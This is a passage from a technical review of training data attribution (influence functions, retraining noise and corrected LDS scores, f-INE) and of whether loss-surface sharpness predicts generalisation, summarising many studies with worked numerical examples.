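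These tests measure whether the top example belongs to the expected category, not whether removing it would change the output. The harmful-data task provides good evidence that the category as a whole matters. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to about 90% of test prompts after training on a mixture, but to fewer than 1% after training on benign examples alone. This result does not show which of the 20 examples mattered, or whether removing any single one would have changed the output.

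Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found almost no rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based methods across 35 fine-tuned models. This means that a test based on shared categories can favour one kind of similarity over another. It doesn't show which kind is right, because they didn't compare the methods against retraining.

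Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the subsets each method selected. RepSim's subsets gave better results on two of three datasets and similar results on the third, an arithmetic dataset. This supports using RepSim to choose useful training data, which is a different task from predicting the effect of removing an example.

Li and colleagues blame three things for the failures:

- **Approximation of the inverse Hessian.** They argue that when the Hessian has few nonzero eigenvalues, its damped inverse is close to a constant, so the curvature has little effect. LiSSA's scores did perform much like plain gradient products. However, the argument fails if the gradients lie mainly in the few curved directions. With curvature of 10 and damping of 0.1, the inverse in such a direction is 0.099, about a hundred times smaller than the constant of 10.
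- **Uncertain convergence.** The accuracy of the influence methods was unstable across checkpoints, while RepSim's stayed high. This is consistent with the non-convergence problem that Bae and colleagues describe.
- **Weight changes that don't reflect behaviour.** Benign and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but had very different effects on safety. This is a weak objection, because influence functions don't rely on distance alone. They multiply the weight change by the query gradient, so two changes of equal length can have very different predicted effects.

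### Recovering data that taught a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues first checked that the training data they wanted to recover had taught the model something. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences with a chosen property. They tested influence functions only on queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

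The properties were four grammatical constructions and a set of facts. Filtering had a large effect on some constructions. At 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words such as "ever" and "anymore", which usually need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Filtering had much less effect on facts. For a model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%, which left only 261 facts to test.

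Each grammar query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. They compared K-FAC with GradSim, which ignores curvature, and TrackStar, which estimates it from compressed gradients. The baseline was BM25, a keyword-search method that gives more weight to rare shared words. The table shows how many of the top ten sentences had the target property.

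| Property | Best influence method | Share of the top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | K-FAC | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" | K-FAC | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | K-FAC | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives, as in "himself" | K-FAC | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | TrackStar | Up to 35% | Lower |
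| Facts, Wikipedia | TrackStar | Up to 26% | Lower |

GradSim was consistently the weakest method, so some form of curvature correction helped. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives because a search for "himself" finds sentences with "himself", which shows that part of the task can be easy. For reflexives and words that need a negation, the influence ranking also depended on having the incorrect sentence for comparison, and most real queries don't come with one.

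Many of the other retrieved sentences were related to the query. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but could still teach a model to match pronouns to their subjects. For queries about facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten, and most of these named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short sentence.

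A low share in this test could therefore mean that the influence function failed, or that the model learned the property partly from sentences without it. Each setting also had only one training seed, so the results don't show how much the rankings would change if the models were retrained.

### Removing the influential sentences

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such related sentences matter by removing them. They trained five language models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each from a different random start. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the sentences with EK-FAC and set aside those that a filter identified as direct examples. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from scratch.

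As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Each retrained model had the same initial weights and data order as the original, apart from the missing sentences. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs not used to compute the scores.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five starts. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points, and the range was 3.2 to 44.4. Random removal changed the average accuracy on any phenomenon by at most 4.7 points. The table shows average accuracy for four phenomena.

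| Phenomenon | Original model | Random sentences removed | BM25's top sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular plurals | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Agreement despite an intervening noun | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Words that "only" permits, such as "ever" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Reflexives in sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

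The damage was also specific to the targeted phenomenon. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. In tests on two phenomena, removing the top 20,000 sentences did about 60% as much damage as removing all 60,000, so the ranking was informative within the selected group as well as at the cutoff.

These results also help interpret those of Sindlinger and colleagues. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them at random did less damage than removing the influential indirect sentences. A sentence without the target property can therefore be a correct answer. The two studies also agree on quantifiers after "there", where direct examples made up 90% of the top 100 sentences in Dai and colleagues' ranking.

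Simple forgetting does not explain the accuracy of 6.3%, because it would leave the model guessing at 50%. The removed sentences were the ones that most favoured the correct answers, so the remaining data may have favoured the wrong ones. The test pairs also came from the same templates as the pairs used for scoring, so some of the damage may concern their wording rather than the grammatical rule.

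Dai and colleagues did not compare the sizes of the predicted and actual effects, or test a version without curvature. Their experiment shows that EK-FAC scores can identify large groups of sentences that matter, but not how much the inverse Hessian contributes or how accurate a single sentence's score is.

### Noise, bias or the wrong question?

| Study | Models | What the scores had to match | Result | Main explanation offered |
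|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Small Iris networks to ResNet-50 | Retraining from trained weights without one example | Rank correlations from 0.97 to below 0.15 | High curvature, lack of weight decay, noisy retraining on ImageNet |
| Bae and colleagues | Logistic regression to a small transformer | Retraining, then the proximal Bregman response | On MNIST, −0.08 to 0.12 for retraining from random weights, 0.52 to 0.99 for the response | Different question |
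| Epifano and colleagues | Small Iris networks to VGG13 | Retraining from trained weights without one example | No significant depth or width effect on Iris; poor match in larger networks | Flawed evaluation |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 and Mistral, 7 billion weights | Expected category | Top example correct for 0.1% to 99% of queries | Approximation, convergence, weight changes that don't reflect behaviour |
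| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2-type, up to 5.6 billion tokens | Sentences with a property the model learned from them | Best method's top ten up to 26% to 86% correct, depending on the property | Indirect evidence; scaling of gradients |
| Dai and colleagues | Five language models, 67 million weights | Damage from removing 60,000 sentences | Median of 12 points more than random removal | Not applicable, as the test succeeded |

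Only Epifano and colleagues set out to repeat an earlier experiment, and they changed which weights they retrained. Bae and colleagues retested how well influence functions match retraining on some of the same datasets and types of network, but they removed random examples. Both studies confirmed that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of removing a single example from a larger image network, but neither confirmed the effect of depth. The three language-model studies compared influence functions against different references, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

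Noise is the best explanation for the ImageNet result, where the retraining results used as a reference were too unstable to test the scores. It may also explain the depth and width trends on Iris, and it probably contributes to the near-zero correlations for random MNIST examples. In all these cases the noise comes mostly from training and retraining, and better curvature estimates would not remove it.

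Bias is the more likely explanation for the below-chance results on Llama 2, because the same kind of wrong example repeatedly ranked highest. Damping also causes bias when the goal is to predict the effect of removing examples, and the linear approximation does too when researchers remove many examples at once. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the data.

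If a model was stopped early, training it further without an example measures more than the effect of removing that example, which is what influence functions estimate. Category tests also measure something different, because sharing a category with the query is neither necessary nor sufficient for an example to have caused the output. The success of Dai and colleagues suggests that influence functions are more dependable for ranking large groups of examples than for predicting the effect of a single one. Repeating their experiment with groups chosen by plain gradient similarity would show how much of that success depends on curvature.

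## How much influence error comes from training randomness?

Suppose a network's loss on a query varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing one training example raises the loss by 0.001 on average. If one run includes the example and an independent run leaves it out, their losses differ by the true effect plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.028. Reducing the standard error of the mean difference to half the effect would take 3,200 such pairs. This noise is one of the explanations in the dispute over whether influence functions are fragile.

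Pairs of runs that share their initial weights and data order need far fewer repeats, because much of the randomness cancels. If the losses of paired runs have a correlation of 0.99, the noise in their difference falls to 0.0028, and 32 pairs are enough. But small early differences can grow during training, so the correlation may be much lower in long runs.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets. They trained a two-layer convolutional network ten times with each training image and ten times without it, keeping the last five checkpoints of each run. They then used a t-test to check whether the training image's average effect differed from zero, and applied the same test to influence scores for comparison. The table shows the average p-values.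 If no image had any effect, a valid test would give an average p-value of about 0.5.

| Training data | What varied between runs | Retraining without the image | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images, three digits | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| 150 MNIST images, three digits | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 |

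On CIFAR-10, the typical effect was indistinguishable from noise, even though each image was one of only 500. A few pairs had clear effects in every experiment, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

A weak effect can still be measured with enough runs. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues therefore define the reference as the effect of removal averaged over training randomness. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested how many runs this takes for a small network trained on the concrete-strength data. They predicted the effect of removing single examples by differentiating through training. The correlation with retraining was close to 0 for individual runs, but approached 90% when they averaged both the predictions and the retrained outputs over hundreds of seeds. The full and reduced runs did not share seeds, so this correlation did not depend on pairing them.

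*LoRIF* (2026), which introduces an attribution method based on compressed gradients, reports a paired test on GPT2-small. The test used 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 randomly chosen text sequences, with 50 seeds per removal. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method. Both are respectable for random examples, most of which probably have small effects. The remaining disagreement could come from the methods or from noise that 50 seeds did not remove.

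### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, showed that a small change in data order can change an influence score. They trained a small network on part of MNIST with two data orders that differed only in the positions of two images of the same digit. One of these images got a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions also selected different sets of important examples across several random data orders, as did TracIn, which adds up gradient products over several checkpoints, and TRAK, which uses randomly compressed gradients.

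They measured agreement by dividing the number of examples that two selections share by the number that appear in either. Two top-ten lists with five examples in common would score 5/15, or 0.33.

Panda and colleagues propose to define influence by how easily someone could tell, from the result of one training run, whether the run had included an example. An observer who sees the loss on a query must choose between "trained with it" and "trained without it". The observer can wrongly report that the example is missing, with probability $\alpha$, or fail to notice that it is missing, with probability $\beta$. Lowering one error rate generally raises the other. If the losses follow two normal distributions with the same spread, a single number describes the whole trade-off:

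$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations. This $\mu$ is the shift in the mean divided by the spread between runs. In the opening example it is $0.001/0.02=0.05$, and an observer who accepts 5% false alarms would notice the removal in only 5.5% of runs. At $\mu=3$, the observer would notice it in 91% of runs.

More runs give a more precise estimate of $\mu$ but do not make it larger, whereas a t-test can make any nonzero effect significant with enough runs. A low $\mu$ means that someone who deletes the example and retrains once probably won't see its effect.

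When the distributions are not normal, there may be no single correct ranking of examples. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. The average gain is the same, but removing the first is better for someone who retrains once, and removing the second is better for someone who trains many models and keeps the best. Panda and colleagues adapt a central limit theorem from privacy research to argue that the trade-off becomes normal when training consists of many small, similar steps, which would restore a single ranking.

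Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of runs, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from one main run and an auxiliary run that helps remove shared trends. At each of many checkpoints, it compares the query's gradient with the gradient of a batch that includes the example and with the gradient of a batch that does not. It treats the two sets of values as samples from the two distributions, tries every threshold for telling them apart, and keeps the $\mu$ that is largest in magnitude. This replaces variation between runs with variation between checkpoints, and the two may differ. Choosing the largest value also inflates the estimate, just as choosing the steepest direction inflates the curvature measured on a batch.

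One test of f-INE used Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, with 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden added to its fine-tuning data. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a gradient-similarity method that uses no curvature. Across three seeds, f-INE's scores varied 64% less relative to their mean. This measure becomes very large for any example whose scores average close to zero, so part of the gap may reflect the scale of the scores rather than their stability. The better detection rate is stronger evidence that f-INE is useful.

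### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict how removing an example shifts the whole distribution of trained models. In principle, this means training several models on the full dataset, predicting how each one's weights would have changed without the example, and comparing the models' outputs before and after the predicted change.

Suppose two training runs give outputs of 1 and 3, and removing an example is predicted to change them by +0.1 and −0.1. The mean would stay at 2, but the spread would shrink. The example's average influence score would be zero, even though removing it would make training more repeatable.

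Such cases appear to be common. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained networks on random subsets of the concrete data and of MNIST, then ranked the subsets twice, by how much they changed the mean output and by how much they changed its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their subsets on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST, about what chance would give. Changes in variance were also harder to predict. In their tests, only differentiating through training predicted them well, and influence functions did not.

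### From training steps to the influence function

Differentiating through training follows an example's effect from step to step. Let $r_t$ be the sensitivity of the weights after $t$ steps to reducing the weight of example $z$. If each step uses all the data and has size $\eta$, then

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The last term is the change in the weights from leaving $z$ out of the current step. The first term carries over the effects of leaving it out of earlier steps, which the curvature $H_t$ partly undoes. Once the weights settle at a minimum, $r$ stops changing when $Hr=\nabla L(z)$, which is the equation behind the influence function.

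Along a single direction with constant curvature $\mu$ and gradient $g$, starting from zero,

$$r_t=\frac g\mu\left(1-(1-\eta\mu)^t\right).$$

With $g=1$ and steps of 0.1, a direction with curvature 1 reaches its limit of 1 within 100 steps. A direction with curvature 0.01 has a limit of 100, but its sensitivity is only 9.5 after 100 steps. In a completely flat direction, the sensitivity is 10 by then and keeps growing, so it has no limit unless the gradient there is zero.

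The convergence theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore uses the pseudo-inverse $H^+$, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero. The pseudo-inverse of a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0 has entries 0.5 and 0. In this notation, the sensitivity approaches

$$r=H^+\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)+r_0,$$

where $r_0$ lies entirely in the flat directions. The theorem does not determine $r_0$, which depends on the path training took and may never settle down.

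The proof first replaces the steps with a smooth path and shows that the sensitivity converges along every curved direction. It then shows that ordinary training with random batches follows this path ever more closely as the step size shrinks, because the batch noise averages out. It assumes that:

- the gradients and Hessians are bounded and change smoothly;
- the step sizes shrink, so that their squares have a finite sum, but slowly enough that the steps themselves add up to infinity;
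- the weights and sensitivities stay bounded;
- the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions at a minimum;
- the nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero;
- smooth paths that start near the minima converge to them quickly and at a uniform rate.

The formula applies even if different runs end at different minima, and it describes how each run would have changed. However, each run must reach a minimum, because the sensitivity is expected to diverge at a saddle point. Real training also stops after finitely many steps, when sensitivities in nearly flat directions can be far below their limits, as in the example with 9.5 and 100.

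The unknown part $r_0$ mattered little on the concrete data, where the gradient of the network's output had only a tiny component in the flat directions. This result is reassuring for small networks, but it doesn't show how large that component is in a language model.

### What noisy retraining does to the LDS

The LDS avoids measuring the tiny effects of single examples by using models retrained on random subsets, usually half the data. If the effects of $N$ examples are additive, the variance of model outputs is $N/4$ times as large across random halves as across leave-one-out models. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is 12,500 times as much signal variance for the same training noise.

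The remaining noise still lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate by how much. Let $F(S)$ be the average output of models trained on subset $S$, and let $G(S)$ be the attribution method's prediction. Averaging $R$ training runs gives

$$\bar f(S)=F(S)+\bar\varepsilon(S),$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average of $R$ independent errors, each with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The errors are unrelated to the prediction, so the covariance of $G$ with $\bar f$ equals its covariance with $F$. But the variance of the outputs rises from $\sigma_F^2$ to $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

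$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad\lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ in three settings, taking the median over queries. The table shows the correlation an observer would measure if the true value were 0.50.

| Data and network | $\lambda$ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
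| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| QNLI (question answering), BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Even a perfect method would score only 0.48 on CIFAR-10 with one seed per subset, and 0.77 with five. Adding more subsets would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. The two language models' outputs varied less between runs than the ResNet's, possibly because the language models started from a pretrained checkpoint rather than random weights.

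The factor is the same for every method tested on the same query and retrained models, so it distorts rankings of methods less than it distorts comparisons between datasets or between studies with different numbers of seeds. Training randomness should have little effect on some earlier results. Hong and colleagues used 50 runs per subset to compare curvature approximations, and with that many runs the noise would lower a correlation by only about 3%, even at CIFAR-10's noise level.

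The same formula shows why single-example tests fail. If the effects of removing images are additive, $\lambda$ for leaving out one CIFAR-10 image is about 12,500 times as large, or 43,000. With one unpaired run per image, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.002.

### Correcting the score with two seeds

With at least two runs per subset, researchers can measure the noise and subtract it. Vary and colleagues calculate the variance between runs on the same subset, average it over subsets, and divide by $R$. They then subtract this value from the variance of the averaged outputs to estimate $\sigma_F^2$.

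Suppose $\sigma_F^2=1$, $\lambda=3.43$ and $R=2$. The averaged outputs have a variance of $1+3.43/2=2.715$, so a true correlation of 0.50 appears as $0.50/\sqrt{2.715}=0.30$. The spread between runs on the same subset gives the noise variance, 3.43. Subtracting half of that from 2.715 leaves a variance of 1, and recomputing the correlation with this variance gives 0.50.

The correction also uses training runs more efficiently. Without it, researchers must split a fixed number of runs between adding seeds, which reduces the bias, and adding subsets, which reduces the random error. According to Vary and colleagues' error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs without the correction, compared with four times with it. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score with two seeds had much less bias than the uncorrected score with 20. Researchers who want to match older five-seed results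 can add the expected noise back in, which took two to five times fewer runs than training with five seeds.

The estimate becomes unstable when noise accounts for nearly all the variance. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues therefore never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance. With two seeds, this limit leaves some of the bias uncorrected for queries with $\lambda$ above 6.

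The formula is exact for ordinary correlations, but the LDS uses rank correlations. If predictions and outputs are jointly normal, $\tfrac6\pi\arcsin(\rho/2)$ converts an ordinary correlation $\rho$ into a rank correlation, so 0.50 becomes 0.48. The average error of this conversion was below 0.006 in 220 settings.

Rank correlations have another bias when there are few subsets. With $M$ subsets, the sample value is off on average by

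$$\frac{3(\tau-\rho^s)}{M+1},$$

where $\rho^s$ is the true rank correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For a normal pair with $\rho^s=0.48$, $\tau$ is 0.33. The bias is then −0.09 with four subsets and −0.014 with 32. Averaging over thousands of queries removes much of the random error but none of this bias.

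A standard correction, $\big((M+1)\hat\rho^s-3\hat\tau\big)/(M-2)$, removes this bias. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected score from 96. Four subsets gave a typical error of only 3.2%, but this took 160 training runs because each subset's output was averaged over 40 runs.

### Noise in the attribution method

Attribution scores also vary, because they depend on which trained model supplies the gradients and curvature, and sometimes on random projections or sampled labels. Averaging the scores of $E$ independent attribution runs reduces this noise, and Vary and colleagues derive a matching formula:

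$$\rho_E\approx\frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+c/E}},$$

where $c$ is the noise-to-signal ratio of the method and $\rho_\infty$ is the correlation for an unlimited number of attribution runs. The differences between two runs are enough to estimate $c$, and so to forecast the score of a larger ensemble. If $c=2$ and two runs together reach 0.30, ten runs should reach $0.30\times\sqrt{2/1.2}\approx0.39$. Most of the forecasts in their plots used two runs and were within 0.008 of the measured score. The single-model version of TRAK on CIFAR-10 was noisier and needed five.

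The two formulas look alike but have different consequences for someone using the scores. The next table combines them for a method with $\rho_\infty=0.50$ and $c=2$, tested at CIFAR-10's noise level.

| Attribution runs averaged | Actual correlation | Measured with one retraining seed | Measured with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

A score of 0.22 can come from a good ensemble with a noisy test or from a poor single run with a less noisy test. Retraining noise lowers the ensemble's score without making its predictions less useful. Noise in the attribution run makes the predictions themselves worse, so correcting the test can't fix them.

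Averaging influence scores over models suits claims about repeated training. For a claim about one deployed model, averaging could remove part of the influence being measured, because scores may truly differ between models that learned different things. Bayesian influence functions instead average over weights sampled around a single trained model.

### Are groups of examples more stable?

If 100 examples each have a true score of 1 and an independent error of 5, their total is 100 with an error of 50, so the relative error falls from 500% to 50%. Errors that the examples share, for instance because all the scores come from the same model, do not cancel this way.

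In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) compared the stability of individual and group attribution scores. They trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks, each with a record of how it was generated, such as whether it had missing values or a misleading shortcut. They calculated attribution scores for different seeds and checkpoints, then measured the rank correlation between the results for single tasks and for scores averaged by generating mechanism.

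| Method | Single tasks | Generating mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Grouping helped every method, but Bouadi and colleagues call the gain modest. Two possible reasons are that errors are shared and that averaging can also shrink the real differences between groups, especially when one task can belong to several groups, as it can here. Scores from checkpoints of the same run may also agree more than scores from separate runs would.

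A stable ranking can still be wrong. Representation similarity was fairly stable, but removing the top 10% of tasks in its ranking did less harm than removing random tasks. By contrast, removing the top 5% in the influence function's ranking lowered the model's ROC-AUC, a measure of classification quality, by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for random tasks.

Groups are also easier to test by retraining. In *LoRIF*'s experiments on the full WikiText-103 dataset, removing the 128 highest-ranked of 232,585 text blocks raised a query's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by 0.87 on average. Three seeds and ten queries were enough to detect this effect, partly because the blocks were chosen for their high scores, but too few to tell whether LoRIF or LoGRA had chosen the more influential set.

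## Can sharpness tell one basin from another?

Besides noise, sharpness measures have two weaknesses that more precise measurement does not fix. The same network function can have almost any sharpness, and two separate basins can have exactly the same sharpness.

### How noise biases each measure

Some sharpness measures are maxima, such as the largest Hessian eigenvalue or the largest rise in loss within a radius. Others are sums or averages, such as the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) or the mean rise in loss over random steps. Noise biases a maximum upwards but does not necessarily bias an average.

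Suppose the loss rises by 0.10 in each of three directions, and each measurement is independently off by +0.02 or −0.02 with equal probability. The average of the three measurements has mean 0.10. Their maximum is 0.12 unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight, so its mean is 0.115. With ten directions, the mean of the maximum is almost exactly 0.12. Repeating the procedure and averaging the maxima doesn't remove this bias, because the average converges to these means, which are above the true value of 0.10.

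The largest eigenvalue of a batch Hessian is too high on average for the same reason. Power iteration estimates this eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. If it stops early, the estimate is too low.

| Measure | Usual estimate | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | Power iteration or Lanczos | Sampling noise raises it; stopping early lowers it |
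| Trace | Random probes | None on average |
| Worst rise within a radius | A gradient step, or the largest of several random rises | Noise in the losses raises it; an incomplete search lowers it |
| Mean rise | Random steps | None on average |
| Adaptive versions | The same methods, with steps scaled to the size of each weight | Same as the original measure |
| Fisher-based (Riemannian) sharpness | Hessian diagonal divided by Fisher diagonal | Noise in the divisor usually raises it; damping lowers it |

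Random steps are a poor way to find the worst rise in loss in a large network. If a network with a million weights has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest are 0.001, a random direction has an average curvature of about 0.0011, about 1/90,000 of the maximum. The largest of several random rises is therefore much closer to the mean rise than to the worst one.

Stepping along the gradient works better but introduces another error. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, take one step of length $\rho$ along each batch's own gradient $g_b$ and average the rise in that batch's loss. For a small step, the rise is about

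$$\rho\,\|g_b\|+\tfrac12\rho^2\times(\text{curvature along }g_b).$$

At a minimum of the full training loss, the batch gradients average to zero, but their average length is not zero. Suppose half the batches have a slope of +0.1 and half have −0.1 along a direction with curvature 1. An uphill step of 0.05 raises each batch's loss by 0.005 because of the slope and by 0.00125 because of the curvature, so four-fifths of the measured sharpness comes from differences between batches.

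### One function, many sharpness values

Even an exact measurement of sharpness can be misleading. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed this for ReLU networks. Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the weights out of it by $\alpha$ leaves every output unchanged but changes the Hessian. A suitable $\alpha$ can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

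Take a network with one hidden unit, an incoming weight $u$ and an outgoing weight $v$, trained to output 1 for an input of 1. For positive $u$, the loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, and at any minimum the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}v^2&1\\1&u^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Weights $(u,v)$ | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Worst rise within 0.1 | Largest adaptive eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.011 | 2 |
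| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 100.01 | 0.50 | 2 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well. Using the volume of the low-loss region does not help, because Dinh and colleagues prove that for a network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite around every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers. In the example, the region is an infinitely long strip along the curve $uv=1$. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem by measuring how the volume shrinks near a solution.

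Adaptive sharpness does not change under the rescaling because it scales the step in each weight to that weight's size. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each Hessian entry by the absolute values of its two weights. In the example, every entry becomes 1 at both points. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) instead combines products of a layer's weights with traces of blocks of the layer's Hessian. It proves that the result does not change if the same factor rescales all the weights into a neuron.

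*Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) introduces a measure of how unevenly a layer's curvature is spread over its eigenvalues. The measure divides the eigenvalues by their sum, so multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change it. But one version adds up the square roots of the eigenvalues, which makes it sensitive to noise near zero. Zhang and colleagues take the absolute value of any negative estimate. Suppose noise turns a million zero eigenvalues into equal numbers of $+10^{-6}$ and $-10^{-6}$. They add nothing to the trace, but the square roots of their absolute values add up to 1,000, while a true eigenvalue of 100 contributes only 10.

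Riemannian sharpness is the trace of $G^{-1}H$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $G$ is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to each weight. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) prove that Riemannian sharpness is invariant when computed with the exact Fisher matrix. They note that their practical estimate, which uses only the diagonals of the two matrices and adds damping to the Fisher diagonal, is only approximately invariant.

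In the two-weight example, the standard probability model for squared error makes the two matrices equal. Without damping, each weight contributes exactly 1, so both networks have a sharpness of 2. The undamped measure just counts the weights whenever the two diagonals are equal. Damping of 0.1 breaks the invariance and gives values of 1.82 and 1.09. Ahmed and colleagues report that their estimate tracks generalisation better than the ordinary trace, but they tested only two small networks, with three seeds per batch size.

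The rescaling argument shows what is possible but doesn't show what training usually produces. Weight decay penalises $u^2+v^2$, which is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second, so it favours the first. Cheng and colleagues found that the ordinary weight norm, which rescaling also changes, can still help explain generalisation in networks trained with weight decay. We therefore have to test whether sharpness is useful for comparing trained networks.

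### Does sharpness predict generalisation?

In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. They scored each measure with Kendall's coefficient, comparing networks that differed in only one training setting at a time. According to Cheng and colleagues, a measure that combined worst-case sharpness with the weight norm scored 0.398, which means that about 70% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. One that used average sharpness scored 0.360. Leaving out the norm made little difference.

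Also in 2020, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues showed that the reliability of such measures can depend strongly on experimental conditions. A measure can perform well on average but consistently rank networks the wrong way round in some settings.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* found such reversals in ImageNet classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Across 11 versions of sharpness, the rank correlation with ImageNet error ranged from −0.21 to 0.20. On test sets with different kinds of images, most correlations were negative, with a low of −0.67, so sharper models tended to do better. The sign could also depend on the radius. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, the correlation for one average-case measure rose from −0.36 to −0.02 when the radius doubled, and to 0.26 when it doubled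 again. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) also found that flatter fine-tuned CLIP models did worse on shifted data, although sharpness measured layer by layer was more informative.

Nakai and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings and five seeds. The table shows Kendall coefficients for sharpness against the gap between training and test accuracy, averaged over the three types. The first three columns use the ordinary test images.

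| Measure | Learning rate varies | Weight decay varies | All settings | All settings, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Trace | 0.32 | −0.24 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Rise after one gradient step | 0.33 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
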